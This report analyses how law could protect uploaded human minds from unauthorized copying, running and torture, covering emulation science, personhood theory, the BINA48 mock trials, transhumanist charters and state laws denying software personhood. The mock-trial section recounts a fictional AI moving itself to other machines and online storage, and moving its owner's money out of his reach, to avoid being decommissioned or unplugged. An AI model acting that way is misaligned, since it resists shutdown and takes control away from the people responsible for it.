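# Legal protection of uploaded minds against unauthorized copying, running and torture

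## What an uploaded person is, and how the law sees one today

An upload is a person's mind running as software. To make one, engineers would scan the person's brain in enough detail to rebuild its working structure in a computer, then run the result, a technique neuroscientists call brain emulation. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being, and no legislature has written a law against copying, running or tormenting an upload. Because a stored mind is a file, whoever holds it can copy it and run it on any suitable machine without the person's consent and without anyone outside noticing. The holder can also make the upload suffer, if the running software is capable of suffering.

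In this report, a scan is the stored file, which does nothing until someone runs it. An instance is one running upload, and several instances can run from one scan. The original is the person whose brain was scanned. A copy may be a second scan file or a second instance, and the two can differ considerably in law.

### From brain to software

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes brain emulation as a sequence of steps. Researchers first record the living brain's activity, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how readily each neuron fires. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map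 of which neurons connect to which others and through how many synapses. Modellers then turn the map into equations, with a rule for when each neuron fires and a strength for each synapse. They tune the values the map leaves open until the model reproduces the recorded activity. Finally, they run the model, ideally joined to a real or simulated body so that what it does changes what it senses.

Scanning destroys the brain, and no existing technology can avoid this. The raw images would also be unmanageable, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a whole human brain. A finished model would be far smaller. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse, and if human neurons needed no more, a model of all 86 billion would take up between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes. That would fit on about one rack of disks, which is little enough data for a determined employee to move.

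Not every program that behaves like a person is an upload. Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by whatever means. It is an emulation only if it matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their illustration is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style, but a question about a childhood memory that the diary omits will most likely get a plausible invention, where an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A statute that protected every "digital copy of a person" would therefore cover a good many chatbots. (Whether the protection should cover uploads alone or every sentient digital mind, meaning one able to have experiences that feel good or bad,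 is a separate matter.)

People already disagree about what counts as an upload. Early in 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a virtual fruit fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats, and its representatives spoke of having uploaded a fly. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons, but it steers the body through only a handful of output neurons, using links that the team chose partly by hand, and it largely lacks learning and hormonal change. Neuroscientists at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body, trained the connection, and got a fly that walks. One reviewer objected that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so the result may be less absurd than it looks, but walking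 is still poor evidence that a simulated fly has a fly's brain.

Work on human brains has barely begun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its neurons. In September 2026 a consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, 166,700 neurons, after the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A month later Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a female fly's wiring in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, but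 only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping only each neuron's number and type of links. This is good evidence that the wiring itself produces behaviour, though not all of it, since one escape pathway worked only after the team added by hand an electrical junction that the map does not record. Scale is no longer the main obstacle. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, but they derived the wiring from MRI, so the model is the size of a human brain but does not copy any person's mind. A synapse-level map of one human brain remains far beyond technical and economic reach, according to a review summarised in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the short companion to the 2025 report, the team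 expects that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute estimates that emulating a human brain will take a few decades.

### What software allows that a body does not

Copying a file is exact and leaves the original unchanged, so the victim of a theft still has the scan and may never learn of the theft. Two instances started from the same scan are alike at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. An operator can also pause an instance. It experiences nothing until someone resumes it, so even a ten-year pause would seem to it to take no time.

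An operator can also change the speed at which an upload runs. At 100 times normal speed, one hour on the clock is 100 hours of subjective time, which is time as the upload experiences it. This would require better hardware, since today's machines struggle to run even a simplified mammalian brain in real time. Resetting an instance to an earlier saved state doesn't require faster hardware, and it erases the instance's memory of everything that has happened since. Human victims of torture usually have injuries or memories that can serve as evidence, but a reset instance has neither, and the only trace may be in the server's logs.

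### Consciousness and identity

Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether an upload would be conscious. Functionalists hold that a mind consists in what the parts of a brain do, whatever they are made of, so a faithful emulation would feel what the original would feel. John Searle objected that a computer model of a storm does not make anyone wet, and saw no reason to think a computer model of a mind would be conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, hold that conventional digital computers are not conscious, whatever program they run. Experiments cannot easily settle the dispute, because a faithful emulation of a person would say it was conscious whichever view was correct. The legal question here is therefore what the law should provide if an upload is conscious.

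People also disagree about whether the upload would be the same person as the original. On one view, a person continues wherever their memories, character and intentions continue, so the upload is the original person in a new medium. On another, a person is a particular living human body, so the upload is someone new with memories of another person's life.

Copying creates a problem for the first view. If two instances run from one scan, each has an equal claim to be the original. They cannot both be the original, because they would then be identical with each other, and one may be in pain while the other is asleep. A defender can reply that continuity preserves a person only while there is a single successor. But then whether Ana survives as an instance in one building depends on whether somebody has started another in a different building, which is hard to believe. Derek Parfit drew a more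 radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that identity is not what matters, and that continuity of memory and character gives us as much reason to care about two successors as about one.

Some legal questions don't depend on whether an instance is the same person as the original. An instance in agony is a victim either way. Consent does depend on it, because the original's agreement is the instance's own only if they are the same person. Otherwise, the instance never agreed to anything, and the original decided for someone else.

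### Persons and things

In law, a "person" is anything that can hold rights or duties. Human beings are natural persons, while companies and municipalities are juristic persons, which get their status from an act of law. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) sets out the two leading theories of what legal personhood is.

The orthodox theory of legal personhood goes back to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who in 1909 defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties and made clear that having either was enough. The definition does not depend on biology, and Gray discussed gods, animals and inanimate objects that earlier legal systems had recognized as persons. On this theory, an upload would become a legal person as soon as a legislature gave it a single right.

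The orthodox theory, which ties legal personhood to holding rights, has difficulty accounting for infants and animals. Some theorists hold that rights protect a person's choices. Infants cannot make autonomous choices, so on that account they have no rights, though the law counts them as persons. Others hold that rights protect interests. Animals would then already have rights under anticruelty laws, yet American courts have refused to recognize a chimpanzee or an elephant as a person. The legal scholar Visa Kurki instead proposes a bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents", none of them necessary and none sufficient. The active incidents include making contracts, bringing lawsuits and answering for one's crimes. The passive ones include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, recognition as a victim in criminal law,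 and not being property oneself. An infant has most of the passive incidents and few of the active ones. Under American slavery, courts imposed an active incident, criminal responsibility, on enslaved people even though they were owned as property.

Under the orthodox theory, a statute that gave an upload a right against torture would arguably make the upload a person, and might conflict with American state laws that deny personhood to software. Under the bundle theory, a legislature could grant an upload a few passive incidents without deciding whether it may vote, marry or inherit. The bundle theory seems the better starting point, because the passive incidents are the ones most useful to someone whom a server operator controls.

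As far as anyone can tell, an upload would not currently be a legal person of any kind. Existing statutes that refer to natural persons mean human beings who have been born, and no statute makes uploads juristic persons. That leaves the law of property and information. The company holding the scan owns its servers like any other equipment. The scan itself is data, and no one has a complete claim to it. The company has its contract and its control of the machines, while the person scanned has whatever rights the contract and privacy law leave her. An instance is a running program, so stopping it, altering it or running a thousand copies raises only the question of whether the operator had permission to use the file and the machine. A court might stretch the law to find otherwise, but no court has yet had to decide.

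### The early legal literature

Few authors have written about the legal side of uploading. In an early six-page paper, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, Muzyka (2014) treats the issue as one of status and asks what legal implications would follow from granting personhood rights to artificial intelligences or emulated humans.

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) gives more weight to vulnerability. Anyone with access to the computer can erase or alter an upload, or copy it without leaving a trace, so for an upload, software security and personal safety are the same thing. Sandberg also proposed that, when in doubt, we should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the system it emulates and treat it accordingly. He was thinking mainly of laboratory animals, but the rule would also suit a legislature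 that has to act before philosophers agree.

Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, give the fullest account of an upload's position under ordinary commercial law. They discuss the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen hosts the minds of the dead. They assume for the sake of argument that the uploads are conscious, and ask how current law would treat them. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. A court in Shenzhen did recognise copyright in articles by the Dreamwriter program, but gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind it. By the same reasoning, an upload's host would own whatever the upload wrote. The upload could not bargain for better terms, because it cannot make a contract.

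Marinotti and Lubin also argue that the terms of service would survive a challenge, because California courts strike down a standard-form contract only if its content is unconscionable, meaning overly harsh or one-sided, and would not count the mistreatment of a non-person as harsh. This step is weaker than the others. California law judges unconscionability as of the moment of signing, when the customer was a living human being, so an estate might still have a case. They are more persuasive on the politics, noting that activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to enter Horizen's world but nobody campaigns for the people already inside. Their analysis concerns a company that acts within its own contract, so it does not cover a thief, who has no contract.

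### Ana's scan

In a hypothetical case, Ana agrees to one scan of her brain, which a company keeps as a backup on its servers in Tennessee. She signs an advance directive, an instruction about what others may do later, that allows the company to run the scan only after her death and only as one instance. An employee takes a copy of the scan file abroad without permission and loads it onto a private server. The employee runs 1,000 instances there at 100 times normal speed for one hour, causing them severe pain, and then resets them. Police later find one instance still running.

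The case assumes a scanner that leaves the brain intact and hardware that runs a mind a hundred times faster than biology, neither of which exists. It also assumes that the instances are conscious. On those assumptions, each instance experienced 100 hours, a little over four days, during the one hour of clock time. Together they experienced 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. After the reset, no instance remembers any of it.

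Under today's legal categories, a prosecutor could describe taking the file as a misuse of data, and the company would be the obvious complainant. No existing category readily describes the hour on the private server. The instance that the police found is evidence on a seized machine, and investigators would ordinarily secure it by copying the disk and switching the machine off.

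## Mock trials and draft charters of rights for conscious software

If the police were about to switch off the one surviving instance of Ana, it might want a court order to stop them. So far lawyers have argued such requests only in mock trials. The lawyer and satellite entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt represented BINA48, a fictional computer whose maker wanted to unplug it, at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco on 16 September 2003. Terasem, an organisation Rothblatt endowed, staged the case again in 2005 and 2006 with new facts and different judges.

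### The 2003 trial

In the mock case described in *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006), the Exabit Corporation had trained BINA48 to take customer-service calls, empathise with callers and pass for human. BINA48 then emailed several attorneys, saying that Exabit meant to disconnect it and alter its hardware and software until it no longer had the same personality. It offered to pay their fees from more than $10,000 it had earned moonlighting as a researcher for Google Answers. BINA48 was not an upload, since Exabit had built it without scanning anyone, but this makes little difference to the legal argument because current law treats neither uploads nor software like BINA48 as persons.

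Rothblatt asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a full trial, on three alternative grounds: battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and animal cruelty. To meet the usual requirements for such an order, Rothblatt argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for lost awareness and lifetime, that BINA48 would probably win at trial, and that Exabit would lose little by waiting because BINA48 was still doing its work. According to a report in the following week's Law Gazette, the session also considered reprogramming without consent and painful technical experiments. The report does not list unauthorized copying, the first thing that went wrong in Ana's case.

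The lawyer for BINA48 argued that a computer intelligent enough to show initiative deserves rights. The company's lawyer replied that a computer can only simulate feelings. The audience, acting as the jury, voted for the injunction, but Joseph McMenamin, acting as the judge, overruled them without deciding whether a computer can have real feelings. According to the ruling, quoted by Fonseca-Klein in *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48, (MD Ala. 2006)*, McMenamin did not think any legislature had given BINA48 standing (the right to sue over a matter that directly affects one), and doubted that a court could supply it. McMenamin would therefore have refused the injunction, but suspended the order so that BINA48's lawyers could appeal.

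In a real American court, the judge would have decided whether to grant an injunction, and the audience's vote would have been advice at most. Suspending the order that refused the injunction would also have left no injunction in force. Rothblatt writes that the suspension effectively gave BINA48 what it had asked for, and the Law Gazette understood it the same way, but to do that a real judge would have had to issue a temporary order against Exabit.

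Starting with standing was realistic, however. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution did not prevent Congress from letting animals sue, but that the statutes at issue did not let them, so the animals lost. McMenamin had reasoned in much the same way the year before. An instance of Ana that sued in its own name would probably lose for the same reason.

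Standing is much less of a problem for prosecutions than for private lawsuits, because the state brings a criminal case and the victim need not be able to sue. People go to prison for torturing dogs, even though dogs cannot sue. (Animal cruelty was the weakest of Rothblatt's three grounds because American anticruelty statutes are mostly criminal and a private plaintiff usually cannot enforce them.) A legislature that wanted to protect uploads quickly could therefore start with criminal offences and decide later whether an upload may go to court.

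### The rehearings

In Terasem's continuation of the story, BINA48 lost its appeals in California. It then learned from internet phone calls that Exabit was about to decommission it, and transferred its program and memory to an identical computer in Florida, replacing the standby software there. Rothblatt treated this as a change of residence. But moving software usually means copying it and then deleting the original. If the California file had survived, there would have been two BINA48s, and a court would have had to decide which was the plaintiff, or whether both were.

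Rothblatt filed again, this time in a mock federal court, and added claims under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process and equal protection. She argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because BINA48 now lived in Florida, and federal courts may hear disputes between citizens of different states. This argument is circular, because BINA48 could not be a citizen of Florida without being a person. The Fourteenth Amendment claim would have been hard even for a human plaintiff, because that amendment restrains governments and Exabit was a private company. The Thirteenth fits better because it also binds private owners, but BINA48 would still have to be a person to be protected by it.

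Two judges reheard the argument on 10 December 2005. David Silverman would have denied standing, and held that BINA48's side could not expect to win in court until "flesh and blood voting people" changed their minds. Anthony Dutton disagreed about the outcome, and the two agreed only to send the question to an appeals court. The earlier hearing, on nearly the same legal question, had ended in a refusal.

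In 2006 the organisers made BINA48 the defendant. Charlie Fairfax, a fictional war veteran who had lost an arm, had bought BINA48 and used it with a brain implant to play the online game EverQuest. He sold his game points for $10 million, then threatened to unplug the computer. According to Fairfax, BINA48 moved the money to an account he could not reach. It also moved itself to online storage. He sued for breach of contract in Alabama, although the two had no written agreement. His claim depended on BINA48 being a person, because property cannot break a contract. The defence replied that he had bought BINA48 as property and threatened it, and could not start calling it a person when that suited him.

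The judge, Gene Natale, would not rule yet because he could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious or whether it was competent to help with its own defence, according to Rosellini (2007), who argued for Fairfax. Natale appointed three experts in artificial intelligence to examine BINA48 and allowed each side to hire its own. He would dismiss the case if BINA48 turned out not to be conscious or not to be competent.

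Natale asked for evidence about the machine, whereas the earlier judges had asked what the law recognised. It's hard to see what the experts could have told him, since their opinions would depend largely on which theory of consciousness they held. The condition about competence is also dangerous, because although dismissal suited BINA48 as the defendant, the same rule would shut out any plaintiff whom torture had left unable to instruct a lawyer. In an ordinary civil case, the court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot take part.

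Natale (2007) later argued from tax law that if the Alabama Department of Revenue sued BINA48 for unpaid tax, BINA48 could not defend itself by pleading that it was mere property. This would support BINA48's personhood on the orthodox theory, under which anything with a duty is a person. The support is weaker on Kurki's bundle theory, because a state could tax BINA48 and still allow its owner to switch it off.

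### Who would qualify

Terasem's lawyers called their client a "transbeman". Fonseca-Klein defines this as a being who claims the rights and obligations associated with being human, but who may fall outside accepted notions of legal personhood. The term would cover people revived from biostasis as well as minds in computers. In a passage that Natale quotes, Rothblatt also suggested that courts compare the authenticity of a robot's plea with that of a plea from a similar human. Both ideas depend on the victim being able to speak up, but whoever runs an instance controls what it can send and to whom. The thousand instances on the private server could have pleaded only with the person tormenting them.

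In *Virtually Human* (2014), the book in which Rothblatt made the fullest case for software rights, the categories are more useful. As The Escapist explains, "mindclones" are conscious copies of a living person's mind, while "bemans" are digital minds based on nobody in particular. BINA48 was a beman in this sense, and an instance of Ana is a mindclone. (There is also a real Bina48, a talking robot head modelled on Rothblatt's wife. Regalado (2014), in *Futurist*, describes it as running conversational software, so it is neither.)

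Rothblatt thinks a mindclone and its original should share one legal identity. Ana could then sue if someone hurt an instance, because she is already a legal person and hurting the instance would be hurting her. The rule would work badly for a thousand instances running at once, which would have to share a single set of rights. It would also let Ana consent to something on behalf of an instance that was begging her to refuse.

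Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposed a test for a machine that asks to be treated as a person rather than as property. It would have a right to personhood if it could interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication, had a sense of being a self and a concern for carrying out its plan for its life, and could live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. A faithful upload of Ana should pass if Ana would. However, the test is too strict for deciding whom a ban on torture should protect, because an infant or a badly damaged upload could not pass it but might still suffer. It is better suited to deciding who may vote or make contracts.

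### The Transhumanist Bill of Rights

The best-known charter comes from Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's 2016 candidate for US president. *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (Fuller 2016) reports that Istvan took the first version, which had six articles, to the US Capitol on 14 December 2015. Zoltan Istvan's *Transhumanist Bill of Rights* says that the document did not stick well to the building in the weather and that some onlookers thought it was all a joke. Supporters have since rewritten the charter collectively, and Version 3.0 dates from 2018.

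The first version covered humans, "sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms". In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), Istvan said the last category was meant for genetically edited beings, which he thought people were forgetting in their concern with robots. Version 3.0 gives its rights to all "sentient entities", including digital intelligences. Both versions would cover a conscious upload, and they differ more in how they would protect it than in whom they cover.

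| | Version 1.0 (2015) | Version 3.0 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without consent | No rule | An express right to prevent unauthorized reproduction of oneself, physical or digital |
| Running without consent | No rule | No express ban, but a right to leave instructions for a time when one is inactive |
| Torture | A general right to end involuntary suffering | An express ban |
| Deletion | A right to an indefinite lifespan through technology | Much the same right |
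| Who may sue | No provision | A general right to a remedy from a competent tribunal |
| Penalty | None for harming a mind | None |

The first version does include a penalty, but for letting cultural or religious views in government policy impede life extension. It is concerned with people who want to live longer and governments that might hinder them, and hardly deals with someone who steals a mind and runs it.

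Version 3.0 is much better on torture, where it adapts the language of existing human rights law. The right to leave instructions is also promising, because a scan that nobody is running is clearly inactive. However, that article was written with cryonics patients in mind and deals with what happens to the body. A company could argue that it does not cover Ana's directive, which concerns how many instances may run and when. The draft is clearer on copying. Article XII lists the creation of "mind clones" among the forms of reproductive freedom, but it also gives all sentient entities the right to prevent unauthorized reproduction of themselves, physical or digital, and calls for laws against duplicating a person's data without authorization. The employee who took Ana's scan would have violated that right.

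Even the charter's own party has had trouble drawing definite conclusions from it. The Rational Argumentator consulted Version 3.0 on a Nevada ballot question about institutions for people with disabilities. It found no position in Article VII on whether the state should pay, because the article promises universal health care to all sentient entities without requiring any particular means. BioEdge's *Magna Carta for transhumanists* (2026) objects more broadly that some of the protected entities do not exist and that no state has any interest in enforcing the document. The first half of the objection is weak, since a law against torturing uploads would be most useful if passed before the first upload exists. The second half is harder to answer, because a right with no court or penalty behind it would not have deterred the employee.

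The *Artificial Intelligence Securitization Act*, a mock congressional bill with invented sponsors, starts from the risks that potentially conscious AI poses to the public rather than the software's interests. Such a bill could regulate every machine on which Ana's instances ran without recognizing the instances as victims.

### Advocacy and drafting

The BINA48 hearings can fairly be criticized as advocacy. Rothblatt argued for the machine, endowed the body that staged the rehearings, and wrote the account of what happened in between. Terasem chose whom to invite to its yearly colloquium, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2012). Anissimov (2008) disclosed in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* that the Rothblatts had covered his expenses. This is a good reason to ignore the audience's vote, but the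 criticism applies less to the judges, since none of them gave BINA48 a final victory even in front of a sympathetic crowd.

The hearings are nevertheless poor evidence of how a real court would rule. The 2003 session began from the premise that computers had reached human-level intelligence, which a real plaintiff would have to prove against well-paid lawyers. None of the judges had to consider how their ruling would affect every other program in the country.

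This matters less to someone drafting a statute, because a mock trial can expose a missing provision as well as a real one can. For McMenamin and Silverman, the obstacle was who may bring the case. A statute can settle that in one sentence by allowing the original, a court-appointed guardian or a public official to sue on an instance's behalf. For Natale, the obstacle was proof of consciousness. That is easier to deal with for an upload than for BINA48, because a statute could protect any instance run from a scan of a human brain. The prosecutor would then have to prove where the file came from, which server records may show, and no panel of experts would have to decide whether the instance could feel.

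McMenamin and Silverman both thought that any change had to come through the political process. Legislators in several American states have since proposed bills against recognizing AI as conscious. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that one of these, Ohio's House Bill 469, declares that no AI system shall be considered conscious.

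## American state laws that deny personhood to software

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted what this report calls exclusion laws, under which software cannot be a legal person or cannot count as conscious. Alexander and Caviola count such bills in 12 states since 2022 (*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, AI Frontiers, 2026). The sponsors had rivers, animals and chatbots in mind, but most of the wording would probably cover uploads too. Even so, none of the four enacted laws would prevent a later legislature from making it a crime to torture an upload.

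### The four enacted laws

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), environmental elements, "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The section does not define personhood or any of these categories. Its first draft referred to "animals", which include human beings, and had no exception for corporations. According to Liebman, its sponsor Tammy Nichols soon introduced a version that exempted both. The legislature placed the section in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, so an upload's lawyer could argue that it only keeps software from suing and does not affect who can be the victim of a crime.

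Liebman correctly describes North Dakota's 2023 law as a definition, although The Regulatory Review counts it as a ban like Idaho's. The bill began as a ban, but a marked-up version, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Personhood status*, shows that legislators removed a sentence that would have denied software personhood and "any right personhood entails". The enacted text, now in North Dakota Century Code's *General Principles and Definitions*, defines a person as an individual (meaning a human being), an organization or a government body, and adds that the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". These definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", so a later criminal statute could include uploads without repealing anything.

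Utah's law is the most thorough. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), governmental entities, including the courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, among them artificial intelligence, weather and astronomical objects. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person, such as a company. The ban could therefore cover granting any single right or only the full set. Liebman describes a Senate hearing at which Senator Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. That favours the full-set reading, although one senator's remark is weak evidence of what the whole legislature meant.

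The restriction on the legislature has little force, because one legislature cannot ordinarily bind the next by statute. The restriction on the courts is more serious. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The Regulatory Review calls the case pending, but Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed it in May 2025 as non-justiciable, meaning that a court could not properly decide the dispute. The law's constitutionality therefore remains open. An upload facing deletion would have a concrete dispute, but the law might also prevent it from suing.

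Tennessee's law matters most to Ana because the company keeps her scan there. The state's general definition once provided only that "person" includes a corporation, firm, company or association. Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) would have excluded software from "person", "life" and "natural person", and defined a human being as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's tracker, still reports exclusions from all four terms. But the Senate rewrote the bill on 6 April 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 837*, and the version that became Public Chapter 781 changes only the definition of "person". FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification* describes the enacted law the same way and records a House vote of 93 to 2. "Person" now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, computer hardware, "a software program" and "any type of machine".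 Tennessee statutes that refer to a "natural person" or a "human being" keep their earlier meaning.

### Bills that declare software nonsentient

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would go further than any of the enacted laws by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. The Ohio House of Representatives' committee record, *Technology and Innovation*, lists three hearings and no vote. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

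Missouri came closer to enacting such a declaration. Its Senate passed SB 1012 on 6 May 2026, but a House committee voted "Do Not Pass" six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. The bill would also have regulated election advertising and, according to Leader Publications, made users responsible for all harm their AI systems caused. Bos (2026), in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, opposed it for the trade association NetChoice, calling it an "untenable regulatory and liability regime". The declaration was probably not why the bill failed, because the same committee voted 10 to 0 for a House measure that contained one, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. That measure died when the legislature adjourned in May.

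Wisconsin's version had one public hearing, in February 2026, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026). Its Senate companion failed. The Assembly bill almost certainly failed too, because another bill before the same committee failed in March under the resolution that sets the session's timetable.

Declaring uploads nonsentient would harm them more than denying them personhood. Anticruelty laws protect dogs without making them persons, but only because legislators accept that dogs can suffer. If running a scan without consent were a crime, a prosecutor could still charge someone with it in a state that had declared uploads nonsentient for all purposes. Convicting anyone of causing an instance pain would be much harder, because under state law the instance would be incapable of feeling it.

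The Ohio bill would also treat the employee who took Ana's scan as the owner of the instances, because it defines an AI system's owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" it. Anything the instances produced or earned would go to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them, who could also be the employee. A court would no doubt look for a way around this. The drafters were thinking about owners who harm other people with software, and made no provision for harm to the software itself.

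### Would the definitions cover an upload?

A lawyer for an instance of Ana could first argue that her intelligence is not artificial. Engineers built the scanner and the computer, but they did not design her mind, which grew in a human brain. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah do not define "artificial intelligence" in their exclusion laws, so a judge there could accept this argument.

Definitions elsewhere in the state codes support the opposite reading. Tennessee Code's *Part definitions* (2024), written for an advisory council, covers systems "capable of performing functions generally associated with human intelligence". Utah Code's *General Provisions* (2024) covers machine-based systems that make decisions influencing "real or virtual environments". An upload would meet both definitions. Each applies only to its own part of the code, but a judge looking for the ordinary meaning might well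 borrow one. Ohio's bill would cover software capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions". Ana's lawyer could reply that an emulation has those functions rather than merely simulating them, but a judge who accepted that argument would be deciding the question the bill is meant to settle.

The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws use the term "inanimate object", which plainly covers a server or a disk. The term fits a running instance of an upload less well, because an instance is a process rather than an object. An upload is inanimate in the sense that it has no metabolism and so is not biologically alive, but the word also suggests something that cannot act or feel.

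Utah's last category is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". The category does not cover an upload, because taxonomic domains are the broadest groups in biology, such as the bacteria, and an upload belongs to none of them. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which is not much help to an upload, because species are groups of organisms. If a court nevertheless held that the instance was Ana, and therefore human, the instance could still be artificial intelligence under the first category, because the words "not a human being", read literally, qualify only the last. However, most judges would probably try hard to avoid holding that a human being had no legal personhood.

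Tennessee's "software program" is the hardest term to avoid. Ana's lawyer could argue that the program is the emulator, which would run anybody's scan, and that Ana is the data it works on, much as a letter is not part of the word processor that opens it. This describes the engineering fairly, but it would almost certainly fail in court, because a running instance consists of the program and the data together, and "any type of machine" would cover most of what "software program" missed. The argument works better for a scan that nobody is running, which may be neither a program nor a machine, but a stored scan cannot suffer and so has much less need for legal personhood.

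Tennessee's law therefore excludes uploads from its general definition of a person, and the other three probably do the same. North Dakota's law is the most open to argument, because it does not define "human being" and its definitions do not apply where the context requires another meaning.

### What a Tennessee prosecutor could charge

Suppose the employee had stayed in Tennessee and run the thousand instances on a server in Nashville, so that the state's criminal law clearly applied.

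| What the employee did | Nearest Tennessee offence | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the scan file | Copying computer data without authorization | Yes |
| Kept the copy | Theft | Doubtful, because the company still has its file |
| Caused the instances pain | Assault | No, because the victim must be a person |
| Kept them on the server | False imprisonment | No, for the same reason |
| Deleted an instance for good | Criminal homicide | No, because it means killing "another person" |
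| Tortured something that can suffer | Cruelty to animals | No, because an instance is not an animal |

The copying charge is strong because Tennessee's computer crime statute covers unauthorized copying as well as unauthorized access, so it would be no defence that the employee's job included using those machines. But the statute grades the offence by value, as it would a theft, so the charge would be the same whether the employee stored the copy without running it or ran it in agony a thousand times.

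Assault is a closer fit than one might expect, because it requires bodily injury, which Tennessee defines to include physical pain and the impairment of a mental faculty. The defence would say that an instance has no body, but the main difficulty is whether an instance counts as a victim. The assault statute refers to injuring "another", and a lawyer could point out that the 2026 law changed only the meaning of "person". A judge would still read "another" as "another person". Judges would probably have read it that way before 2026 too, so the new law mainly removed an argument for covering instances rather than a protection they already had.

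Ana, as the original, keeps some rights. Orrick's tracker describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Ana could sue under the act if the employee published a recording of an instance speaking in her voice. It would not help her with the hour on the server, because the employee made nothing public.

### The sponsors' reasons

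The early laws were mainly about nature and animals. Nichols told Idaho legislators that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources, and that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported her bill as a defence of the right "to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". This reason most directly opposes an upload's interests, because it would protect a server owner's control over whatever runs on the server.

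Liebman checked the three examples Nichols gave and found them all misleading. No court had ruled on the Georgia oak that supposedly owns itself. An Argentine appeals court had already vacated the ruling that an orangutan named Sandra was a person. The robot brothel planned for Houston never opened because the city council prohibited it. Liebman calls this a moral panic, and notes that Republicans in the two states voted 162 to 5 for the bills, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against. The party divide seems to have narrowed as the bills have come to cover only AI. Tennessee's bill passed the state House with two votes against, as did an Oklahoma bill in March 2026.

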